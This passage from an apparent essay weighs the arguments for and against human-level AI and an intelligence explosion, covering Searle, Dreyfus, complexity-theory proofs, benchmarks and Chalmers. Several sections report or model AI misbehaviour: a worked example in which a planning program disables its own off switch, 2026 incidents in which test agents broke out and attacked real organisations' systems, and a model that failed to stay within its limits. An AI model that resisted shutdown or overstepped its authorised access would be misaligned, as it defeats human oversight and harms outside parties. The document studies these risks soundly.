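If functionalists are right, a sufficiently detailed emulation of a brain would probably be conscious. That doesn't imply that a language model is conscious, because it is organized very differently from a brain, even if its sentences resemble ours. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues assumed functionalism for the sake of argument and drew fourteen signs of consciousness from leading scientific theories, such as a central workspace that makes information available to the whole system. They found that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that had these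 signs.

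## Could a machine without understanding or consciousness still surpass or endanger people?

Even if Searle and Bishop are right that no computer will ever understand or feel anything just by running a program, Hawking's forecast could still come true, because writers on superintelligence define it by what a machine can do.

Good defined his ultraintelligent machine by its success at intellectual activities. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, required an intellect that far outdoes the cleverest people at almost everything, from creative science to getting on with others, and left open whether it would be conscious. He points out that companies and the scientific community don't meet this definition because, although they can do things no individual can, they are much worse than one person at some tasks, such as holding a conversation. Chalmers requires a machine at least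 as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He measures this by behaviour alone, because he thinks machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

These definitions don't prove that anyone could build such a machine, but they identify what matters to the forecast. If machines did science, ran companies and fought wars better than people, they would supersede us whether or not they felt anything.

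Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would need some physical counterpart of meaning. But he explained meaning in the brain in terms of groups of neurons that work together, and engineers could presumably build something similar. Searle might refuse to call the result "meaning", but he would have no reason to think the machine would perform worse.

Searle accepts that a machine could behave as a brain does. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) denies that the mind is a program but says that a computer can obviously simulate the brain's operations, just as it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. He thinks this follows trivially from the Church–Turing thesis. But it follows only if someone can describe what the brain does as a precise series of steps, and Penrose would deny that anyone can.

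If a simulated engineer designs a chip, the design is real, and a factory can make the chip. Most intellectual work is like this, because its product is information. A simulation isn't always as good as the real thing, though. Trading in a simulated stock market, for example, doesn't earn real money.

### Is there a task that only a conscious being can do well?

A critic who wants to block Hawking's forecast therefore needs a second premise:

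1. No computer understands or feels anything just by running a program.
2. Some task that people care about requires understanding or consciousness to do well.
3. So no computer can do that task well just by running a program.

The Chinese room doesn't support step 2 and assumes something close to the opposite, since the man in the room gives perfect answers without understanding them. Dancing with Pixies doesn't support step 2 either, because the robot says "I see red" at the right moment whether or not it sees anything. Penrose's argument from Gödel does identify a task, but it fails for other reasons.

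Bishop's more practical candidate is telling soldiers from civilians. He quotes a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that describes a frightened mother running after her two children and shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognize her fear and the children's game and hold fire, but an autonomous weapon might detect two armed individuals and a third person running towards it. The report draws on the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello, who argue that a system without emotions couldn't predict people's emotions from its own states.

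That may be true, but people can also predict someone else's mental states without drawing on their own. A doctor who has never had a migraine can learn to recognize one, and a zoologist can predict what a bat will do without knowing how it feels to be a bat. Emotions can also worsen judgement, since a frightened soldier may shoot too soon. The example shows that the task is hard and that a weapon that only detects guns would do it very badly. To show that the task requires feelings, someone would need evidence that machines without feelings keep making mistakes that people don't, however well engineers train them.

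Bishop's other evidence comes from image recognition. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that they could make a neural network misclassify a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. The same change often caused errors in a second network trained on different pictures. Bishop takes this as a sign that such networks don't categorize cats as people do. He seems right, and this is a difference in performance, which step 2 requires. But it doesn't show that consciousness would prevent such errors. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found that images altered to make several networks misclassify them could also mislead people who saw them for less than a tenth of a second. People make up for such mistakes partly by looking again, which a machine can also do.

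A more general argument for step 2 comes from evolution. If consciousness evolved because it helped our ancestors survive, it must have improved what they did, so a creature without it would presumably do something less well. This argument is reasonable, but it shows only that consciousness was the way our ancestors came to do something useful. An unconscious machine might do the same thing differently, just as aeroplanes fly faster than birds without flapping their wings. Consciousness might also be a by-product of something else that was useful.

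Finally, some tasks require consciousness because it's part of what people want. Someone who is grieving may want a friend who actually feels sorry for her, and a machine that says the same words doesn't give her that. If Bishop is right about feelings, computers will never be able to do this task. But that would do little to stop machines from overtaking people, just as people decide what happens to chimpanzees' forests even though chimpanzees are better company for each other than people are.

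None of these candidates gives much support to step 2. The premise could still be true, since nobody has a machine that does everything people do, but the arguments about the Chinese room and about rocks give no reason to believe it.

### Does a machine need goals of its own?

Bishop has another reason for thinking that machines won't take over. He argues that a robot can't form goals without consciousness, understanding and creative insight, and that any goals it seems to have reflect a deep-rooted longing in its designer. So he asks why a robot would set out to subjugate mankind unless an engineer explicitly programmed it to.

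This rests on the view that real goals come from a creature's own needs, such as food or warmth. Bishop and Slawomir Nasuto discuss animals that an experimenter steers by remote control, for example by shining light on neurons that have been made sensitive to it. The animals' movements then have nothing to do with their needs. Bishop and Nasuto also discuss robots controlled by living neurons grown in a dish, and conclude that even these robots lack real intentions, because the experimenter imposes the link between sensing and moving. On this view, an ordinary robot has even less basis for real goals, because it has no cells to keep alive.

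Searle made a similar argument in his 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. According to The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he thought we need not fear superintelligent computers "intentionally setting out on their own to destroy us". Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes Searle's reason, that malicious motivation must be real to be dangerous and can't be real without consciousness. Yet Searle also says in the review that behaviour is enough for many purposes, and that nobody cares whether a computer that flies planes or wins at chess is conscious.

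Hibbard replies that Searle is wrong, because the danger lies in what the machine does. Searle's example of chess supports Hibbard. A chess program feels no hostility towards its opponent and has no desire for his queen, but it takes the queen because that leads to a win. Its programmers gave it the goal of winning, but they didn't specify that move, and they may be unable to beat it.

Hawking described the same kind of danger when he answered questions from the public, writing that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence" (Tegmark, 2015, *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*). He compared people to ants on land that a hydroelectric project is about to flood. The engineer in charge doesn't hate ants, but they drown because he wants the electricity.

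In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine chooses the actions it expects to achieve it. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) reports that Russell agrees with Bishop that machines have no objectives of their own, but draws the opposite conclusion. Because the objective comes from us, so does any mistake in it, and a more intelligent machine is more likely to achieve the mistaken objective. Russell thinks specifying our objectives completely and correctly is too difficult for this model to work in the real world.

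None of this depends on a theory of consciousness. Vernon's *AI and forgetting being human* quotes Russell as saying that "we really do know nothing" about consciousness, and that no one in AI is working on making machines conscious. The second claim is slightly exaggerated, since Bishop mentions a British research grant of around £500,000 to a team that hoped to produce consciousness in a humanoid robot called Cronos.

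Hawking also answered a reader who asked whether an AI would have a drive to survive. He said designers could in principle give it any drives, but a very intelligent AI would probably develop a drive to survive and acquire resources as a step towards whatever goal it had. He credited this idea to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro.

A small calculation shows how it works. Suppose a company tells a planning program to make as many parts as it can in ten days. It can make 100 parts a day, and each morning there is a 10 percent chance that someone switches it off for good. If it simply gets on with the work, the expected number of parts is

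100 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 586

Alternatively, if it is still running after the first morning, it can spend that day disabling the switch and then work for the other nine days without interruption. The expected number is then

0.9 × 900 = 810

A program that compares plans only by the number of parts they produce will disable its off switch if doing so yields more parts, even though nobody told it to protect itself and it has no fear of death.

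The result depends on the numbers. If the daily chance of a shutdown is 1 percent, the expected totals are about 947 parts if the program leaves the switch alone and 891 if it disables it, so it will leave the switch alone. The result also depends on the objective. Russell proposes machines that are uncertain what people want, which he expects to be easier to control. Such a program could treat someone reaching for the switch as evidence that people don't want more parts. So the drive to survive isn't inevitable, but designers have to get the objective right to prevent it, and Bishop's argument doesn't help them do that.

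Events in 2026 made this danger less hypothetical. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke out of the test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during misconfigured tests.

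These incidents fall far short of subjugating mankind, and the agents didn't come up with the idea of attacking, since their tests called for hacking. But their developers had not authorized attacks on these targets. Bishop could say that the agents had no goals of their own and were only reflecting what their designers had asked for. If he is right, a machine without goals of its own can still do serious harm that its designers never intended.

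### Artificial stupidity

Bishop does see a danger in AI, which he calls "artificial stupidity" in a short comment, *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*. People may give machines decisions that the machines are too limited to make, and several such machines may then react to one another in ways that nobody planned.

He worries most about autonomous weapons, because he doubts that current or foreseeable AI could reliably meet three obligations under the laws of war:

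- to tell combatants from non-combatants,
- to respond in proportion to a complex military situation,
- to judge when military or moral necessity justifies force.

The second part of the danger is escalation, which he illustrates with two sellers' pricing programs on Amazon. In April 2011 they raised the price of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, a biology book from 1992, to $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. The biologist Michael Eisen watched it happen and worked out the rules. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other seller's program set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's. Eisen guessed that this second seller didn't own a copy and planned to buy the first seller's if anyone placed an order.

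Each rule makes sense by itself. Together they multiply the price by about 1.268 every time both programs have had a turn:

0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a book that starts at $100 passes $23 million after 52 rounds. Neither program had a maximum price, and nobody was checking the prices.

This is a good example of artificial stupidity, but it also counts against Bishop's argument about goals. Nobody explicitly programmed either machine to ask for $23 million. The programs followed the sellers' instructions exactly, but those instructions left something out. Russell would describe the case similarly.

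The price did no harm, because nobody had to pay it and the sellers could lower it. Bishop fears the same pattern between armed machines, where the first mistake may kill someone. He cites a July 2010 *Stars and Stripes* report about the sentry robots on South Korea's border. A spokesman for the manufacturer, Samsung Techwin, said that the robots wouldn't fall asleep, as human soldiers do, or fear the enemy. Bishop warns that if North Korea responded with robots of its own, a minor border incursion could escalate into a nuclear confrontation.

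People in a nearby command centre operated the robots in that report remotely, so the robots weren't yet a case of this. The operators are a safeguard that the two booksellers lacked, but it works only if they have time to think. If an enemy's machines fire within a second, an army has a strong reason to stop waiting for its own operators.

The dangers Bishop and Hawking describe call for different precautions. Better AI should make some of Bishop's cases rarer, because a weapon that recognizes a toy gun won't fire at the child holding it. Hawking's danger grows as machines improve, because a more capable machine will find more ways to reach a badly chosen goal. Escalation doesn't fit either pattern neatly, because two very capable machines can still make a conflict worse if each responds well to the other and neither side has told its machine when to stop.

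## Could human-level AI be possible in principle but out of reach in practice?

Premise 2 is that people can build a machine that does what a mind does. It could be false even if premise 1 is true, because a suitable program might exist but be impossible for anyone to find. Hawking defended premise 2 mainly by citing Moore's law, but several critics have argued, for different reasons, that faster computers won't be enough.

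### Dreyfus and the first step

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known early critic of AI. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had announced that machines could already think, learn and create, and would soon handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Dreyfus thought such forecasts rested on a "first-step fallacy", a phrase he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. When a program does something simple that looks intelligent, its makers assume they have taken the first step towards full intelligence. But steady progress need not lead there, just as someone climbing a hill keeps getting higher but never reaches the sky. A reviewer of Dreyfus's book on AI in The New York Review of Books agreed that small early successes had made researchers overconfident.

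Most AI programs of the time consisted of facts and explicit rules, and Dreyfus argued that skilled people don't work that way. A learner may change gear at a speed the instructor has named, but an experienced driver goes by the sound and feel of the engine and couldn't state a rule that covered every hill, load and bend. Any such rule would also need another rule for when to apply it, and so on without end. At some point people just see what matters in a situation. Dreyfus thought they can do this because they have bodies and needs and have grown up among other people.

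In 1960, Bar-Hillel illustrated the problem of context with a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it in the pen. Readers know that "pen" means a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program would let a computer work this out, since it would need an encyclopedia's worth of facts and a way of picking the relevant one.

Dreyfus was largely right about rules. The Cyc project spent decades writing down common sense by hand and never came close to human-level AI. But neural networks don't need anyone to write the rules down. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart distinguished a school of AI based on logic from one based on statistics and modelled on the brain. They thought networks avoided some of the old problems, but doubted that a network would generalize as people do unless it shared our bodies, needs and culture. Language models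 share only the culture in their training text, yet they handle the sentence about the pen easily.

The first-step fallacy is a good objection to anyone who infers from steady progress that success is certain, but it doesn't show that success is impossible. To show that, a critic has to identify something that would stop progress before it reaches human-level AI.

### Are brains too complex to engineer?

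Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, claim to have identified it. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They argue that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons:

1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system.
2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets it operate inside a computer.
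3. So nobody can engineer a machine that equals human intelligence.

For Landgrebe and Smith, a complex system has many parts that keep changing how they affect one another, and its past behaviour may be a poor guide to its future behaviour. A die, by contrast, keeps showing each face about a sixth of the time, so a few thousand throws are enough to predict how often each will come up later. In a conversation, anyone may raise a subject that nobody has raised before. Landgrebe and Smith infer that no set of equations can describe conversation, and that no sample of past conversations, however large, can represent it.

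Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) that overcoming these barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. The second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), keeps the core argument, which is probably the most developed of its kind. The reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* looked for the best book-length argument against imminent, world-ending AI and chose theirs.

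The weak point is the inference from step 2 to step 3, because people can build things they can't model. Breeders produced sheepdogs without a mathematical model of a dog's brain, and evolution produced human brains without any mathematics. Engineers choose a language model's network and training procedure, and training produces abilities they had not described in equations.

Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a trained network is itself a mathematical model, and that a model fitted to past examples will fail when the world changes. This does happen, but people also do worse in unfamiliar situations. The objection therefore depends on how much worse the machine does, which we can learn only by testing it.

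One of their chapters argues that machines will not master human language. The book came out in August 2022, about three months before ChatGPT. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then say which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of character, the judges picked it 73 percent of the time. Five minutes is too short to show mastery of conversation, but the result is much better than anyone should expect if conversation were beyond mathematical modelling.

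### Is learning to act like a person intractable?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept for the sake of argument that thinking is computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists (premise 1). They attack premise 2 by claiming to prove that finding such a program by learning from data is intractable.

A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives alphabetizing a list as an example of an easy problem. Sudoku belongs to a wider class called NP, which contains problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP. Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems are intractable, but nearly all computer scientists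 believe they are.

Van Rooij (2015), in *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science’s blessing*, illustrates this with a method that needs 2ⁿ steps, on a computer that takes a thousand steps a second. An input of size 30 takes 12 days, and an input of size 50 takes about 35,000 years. A method that needs only *n*² steps would finish the larger input in two and a half seconds. Faster hardware makes little difference to the first method. A computer a million times faster could handle size 50 in 13 days, but size 70 would take it about 37,000 years. So if building human-level AI is intractable in this way, the hardware gains predicted by Moore's law won't be enough to make Hawking's argument work.

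The proof is about an imaginary engineer called Dr. Ingenia. She can draw as many examples as she likes of a situation *s* together with something a person might do in it. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that behaves a little more like a person than random choice would:

Pr[*A*(*s*) is human-like] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

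Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of those a person might show in situation *s*. If there are eight possible behaviours and a person might show two of them, random choice succeeds a quarter of the time, and the program must beat that by at least ε(*n*). This margin may shrink as the situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by a fixed power of their length *n*. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, but her chance of success can't be negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

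They compare it with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives yes-or-no questions with their answers, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a fast program of at most a certain length gets every answer right, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which. This sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard. The argument then runs:

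1. Suppose a fast learning method *M* solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Give *M* the questions as if they were situations, and the answers as if they were human behaviour.
3. *M* produces a program. Test it on fresh questions, repeat the procedure many times, and keep the best program.
4. If the best program does noticeably better than guessing, a perfect program exists, since otherwise no program of that length could have done so well. If it doesn't, then almost certainly no perfect program exists, because *M* would have found a good one.
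5. So *M* would solve an intractable problem quickly, which is impossible. Therefore *M* doesn't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system people build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human until someone tests it rigorously. They add that engineers can't avoid the problem by building a mind piece by piece, because putting the pieces together would be intractable too.

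### Hard problems with easy cases

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to step 2. Dr. Ingenia's method is supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the questions in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any source, as long as a computer can generate them quickly. A method that learns human behaviour very well might fail on those questions, and then no contradiction follows. The proof works only if *M* has to learn from *every* such source. It shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

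Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If we replace "what a person would do in this situation" with "the right label for this photograph", the proof works exactly as before and seems to show that no machine can feasibly learn to label ImageNet. But a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The same reasoning would even imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture is brighter or darker than a fixed level.

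This objection is decisive against the proof as it stands. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases of a problem, and the cases that people care about may be much easier. For example, deciding whether an arbitrary logical formula can be true is NP-hard, but it is easy if the formula is a list of conditions that each involve only two variables. According to Communications of the ACM, better algorithms and hardware now let people tackle many problems of this difficulty, but have brought little progress in breaking cryptographic codes. To repair the proof, someone would have to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases, like codes, rather than the easier ones, like photographs.

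Guerzhoy thinks this would be difficult because it would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has, and would have to deal with the fact that every learning method favours some patterns over others. For example, the network that learned ImageNet was built to look for the same shapes anywhere in a picture, which suits photographs very well. There may be no equally suitable method for human behaviour, but nobody has shown this, and Guerzhoy says he hasn't proved the opposite either.

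Van Rooij made a similar point herself in 2015. She wrote that a theory of a mental ability may be intractable only because it covers too many inputs, including some that people never encounter, and that a narrower theory of the same ability may be tractable. This seems to apply to AI-by-Learning too.

Children also learn to behave like the people around them in a few years, so human behaviour can be learned. A child starts with a brain that evolution has prepared for the task, and engineers may not find an equally good starting point. That would be a practical difficulty, but the theorem gives no estimate of its size.

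Even a repaired proof would not fully establish premise 2, because AI-by-Learning requires a program to act like a person, while human-level AI only has to do a person's intellectual work about as well. For example, a chess program can beat every human player without playing the moves a human would.

### Do machines need bodies?

Bishop and Nasuto's view that real goals depend on a body with needs of its own threatens premise 2 only if lacking a body makes a machine worse at something. That is plausible in some cases. People learn what "heavy" means partly by lifting things, and nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a book. But people born blind know a good deal about which colours look alike from hearing others talk about colour. Language can evidently make up for some missing experience, though it is hard to say how much.

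The argument from embodiment seems strongest for physical skill, which has been harder to automate than chess or algebra. But human-level AI is about intellectual work, and a machine that was clumsy with its hands could still design an experiment and ask a person to carry it out.

### Can a machine believe what the data don't support?

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that AI and people get knowledge in different ways. AI predicts from data about the past, while people form theories about causes and then act to get new data. People sometimes hold beliefs that the existing evidence counts against. Felin and Holweg call this a "data-belief asymmetry" and think new knowledge depends on such beliefs.

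Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. By around 1900 most attempts had failed, and some eminent scientists thought the problem hopeless. The Wright brothers believed it could be solved and treated lift, power and steering as separate problems. When their gliders produced less lift than the published tables predicted, they built a wind tunnel and measured it themselves. A system that only predicted from the texts of the time would presumably have predicted that attempts at flight would keep failing.

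Felin and Holweg also compare how much language children and language models learn from. They estimate that a child hears about 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million in five years, while the largest models of early 2024 trained on about 13 trillion word fragments, roughly 350,000 times as much language. A person reading 150 words a minute without a break would need more than 164,000 years to read that much. Children also see, touch and taste things, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but the gap is so large that machines must learn much less efficiently than people.

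Machines can generate new data instead of relying only on records of the past. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing millions of games against itself, and it became stronger than the best existing chess program. Some of the moves it played most often contradicted what human experts believed. Felin and Holweg could fairly reply that chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, while the Wrights first had to work out what to measure. The network that predicted the orbits of planets without learning the law of gravitation also supports their view. But if the difference is that people experiment, engineers can build machines that experiment too, and the best evidence is how well those machines do.

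### How have the predictions held up?

Both sides have a poor forecasting record. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he said that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years.

The sceptics did no better with particular tasks. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even at an amateur level, and in 1967 he lost to one, although he later said that he had only been describing the programs of the time. According to Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), he also argued that a computer couldn't move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert was hostile to Dreyfus, so Dreyfus may have put it more carefully. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of its 29 table tennis matches against people, beating all the beginners and losing to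 all the advanced players. AI systems have also proved new mathematical theorems, as described earlier.

Dreyfus's practical advice has aged better. According to *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”*, he recommended in 1965 that researchers aim for a symbiosis of people and computers, with computers doing the symbol processing they do best.

More recent tests try to measure general ability, and some deliberately use tasks that people find easy and machines find hard. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 expert questions from many subjects. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

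| Test | Earlier best result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | under 5% (March 2025) | 84.6% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | under 10% (January 2025) | 48.4% (February 2026) |
| METR's time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, 2023) | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, 2026) |

The February 2026 results are both for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, and they probably understate what the newest models can do.

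ARC-AGI-3 matters most here because it tests something fairly close to what Felin and Holweg say machines can't do. A player has to form a theory of an unknown game, test it by acting, and change it when it fails. People can solve all the games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September, six months after the best model had scored 0.5 percent. So machines can do a good deal of this kind of exploring, at least in small artificial worlds, though the Wrights faced a much larger problem that nobody had designed to have a solution.

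The 62.7 percent score depends on the harness, the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and manages its notes. The foundation uses the same standard harness for every company's models. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with a different harness that used memory features OpenAI designed. The lower score is better for comparing models, but the higher one is a fair measure of what the whole system can do, since people are also allowed to take notes. The gap between the scores shows how much the result depends on the software around the model.

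ARC-AGI-3 also scores efficiency. It divides the number of moves a person needs by the number the system makes, and squares the result. A system that takes twice as many moves as a person to finish a level gets only a quarter of the credit. The score of 0.5 percent in March didn't mean that the model had solved only one level in 200, so some of the later rise came from playing more efficiently.

Errors in a test can distort scores as well. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicts about 29 percent of the official answers to the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. If that is right, someone who answered all of those questions correctly would still get a mediocre score. Models can also score too high because they have seen a test's questions in training. OpenAI found both problems when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a popular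 programming test, in February 2026.

METR's figures need the most care. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Most of its tasks involve software and have a clear measure of success, which many jobs lack. The main figures also require a model to succeed only half the time, which is a low standard. In November 2025, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, but the figure fell to 27 minutes when the required success rate was 80 percent.

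That unreliability is one of the main gaps that still separate these systems from human-level AI. Another is that they learn slowly from experience. Unlike a new employee, who remembers last week's mistakes, a language model has adjustable numbers that normally stay fixed after training, so it depends on notes and whatever its harness supplies. These systems also sometimes exceed their instructions. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

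Engineers may overcome these weaknesses with more of the same methods, or they may need ideas that nobody has had yet. Dreyfus's warning about hills applies here, because we can't tell which from the rise in test scores. But sceptics who claimed to know the limit of these methods have so far either set it too low or failed to show that it exists.

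## Would human-level AI go on to produce superintelligence?

Premise 3 is that human-level AI would go on to build better machines, faster and faster. It rests on Good's argument that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, a machine better than any they could design would also be better than the first one. This successor could then design a still better machine, and so on. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

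I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. That is too strong, because his argument doesn't show how large the improvements would be. Each machine could be better than the last while the total improvement stayed small, just as the sequence 1.9, 1.99, 1.999 keeps rising but never passes 2. Good also compared the machine with any one person, whereas thousands of people contribute to a modern AI system. A machine slightly better than each of them might still be worse than all of them together, though its owners could run many copies of it.

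### Chalmers's version

Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form in 2010. It has three premises:

1. Before long there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence.

Chalmers uses "soon after" to mean within decades, and he adds "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a disaster or a ban. He doesn't count every obstacle as a defeater, since his conclusion would then be only that there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it.

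Chalmers supports the first premise with the arguments from emulation and evolution described earlier. The second depends on whether people build human-level AI with a method that is easy to extend. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but he observes that better sex wouldn't make the babies geniuses. Similarly, making a brain emulation more accurate only makes it more like the original brain. But people can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, so AI built that way would probably not stay at the human level for long.

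The third premise rests on a chain of machines, each building a more intelligent successor. Suppose the first machine to surpass people is 10 percent more intelligent than they are, and each machine can build one that is 10 percent more intelligent than itself. The 49th machine will then be more than 100 times as intelligent as people. To get this result, Chalmers assumes what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a gain of 10 percent leads to a gain of only 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 percent above the human level.

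Chalmers admits that this is probably the best place to attack the argument, and he replies by comparing Turing with an average human. He thinks the difference in their design abilities was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human would have designed nothing important. The example shows that a small advantage can matter a great deal once, but not that the next small advantage will matter as much.

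Chalmers also shows that the argument needs only one ability that a machine can use to improve that same ability, such as programming, and a link between it and the abilities people care about, such as doing science or waging war. It doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. The link could fail, since a machine might become a superb programmer and remain a poor diplomat. Chalmers answers that such a machine might be able to write a different program that was good at diplomacy. This seems more likely for skills that a program can practise easily than for skills that take years of dealing with people.

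Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that people or machines will choose not to produce superintelligence. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government wouldn't try to prevent such AI, because that would only make it more likely that a foreign power would build it first. A very intelligent machine might also decide that creating a successor was not in its interests.

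### One number decides how fast it goes

A simple equation makes the proportionality thesis precise. Let *I* be the machines' capability, measured by how much AI research they can do, and suppose it grows at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*ᵖ

The constant *k* sets the initial pace, and *p* sets how strongly progress feeds back into further progress. If *I* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 a year, the solution for any *p* other than 1 is

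*I* = [1 + (1 − *p*)*t*]^(1/(1 − *p*))

When *p* is 1, *I* grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69 years. When *p* is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and *I* becomes infinite after 1/(*p* − 1) years. When *p* is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

| *p* | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 12 | 36 |
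| 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | infinite |
| 2 | infinite | | |

As with Solomonoff's equations, an infinite result means that the equation no longer holds. Chalmers thinks machines might still reach the limits of what is physically possible. The table also shows that it would be hard to predict the outcome from early results. The rows for 0.9, 1 and 1.1 are nearly the same after one year but lead to completely different futures.

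In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Walsh (2016) points out that the shape of such a curve depends on the scale, since exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. This is a good reason to define *I* by research output, so that doubling *I* means doubling the amount of research done, whatever we think intelligence is.

People who expect an intelligence explosion usually expect very fast growth. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he thinks the claim that intelligence would grow this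 fast is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence.

### Do good ideas get harder to find?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the first fish are easy to catch but the ones that remain are shrewder and live deeper. For example, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, yet crop yields grew 15 percent more slowly.

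Thorstad's most relevant example is Moore's law. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Companies kept up the pace of improvement only by spending far more on research. Thorstad infers that AI research will probably get harder in the same way, and that even a small decline in productivity would add up over many generations of machines.

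Harder research lowers *p*, but it doesn't always bring it below 1. Suppose the difficulty of the next improvement grows in proportion to *I*ʰ, where *h* is a number we have to measure. As long as people do the research, they have to keep hiring more researchers to maintain the same rate of growth. If the machines do the research, the effort grows in proportion to *I* without any hiring. The growth rate is then

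(d*I*/d*t*) / *I* = *kI* / *I*ʰ

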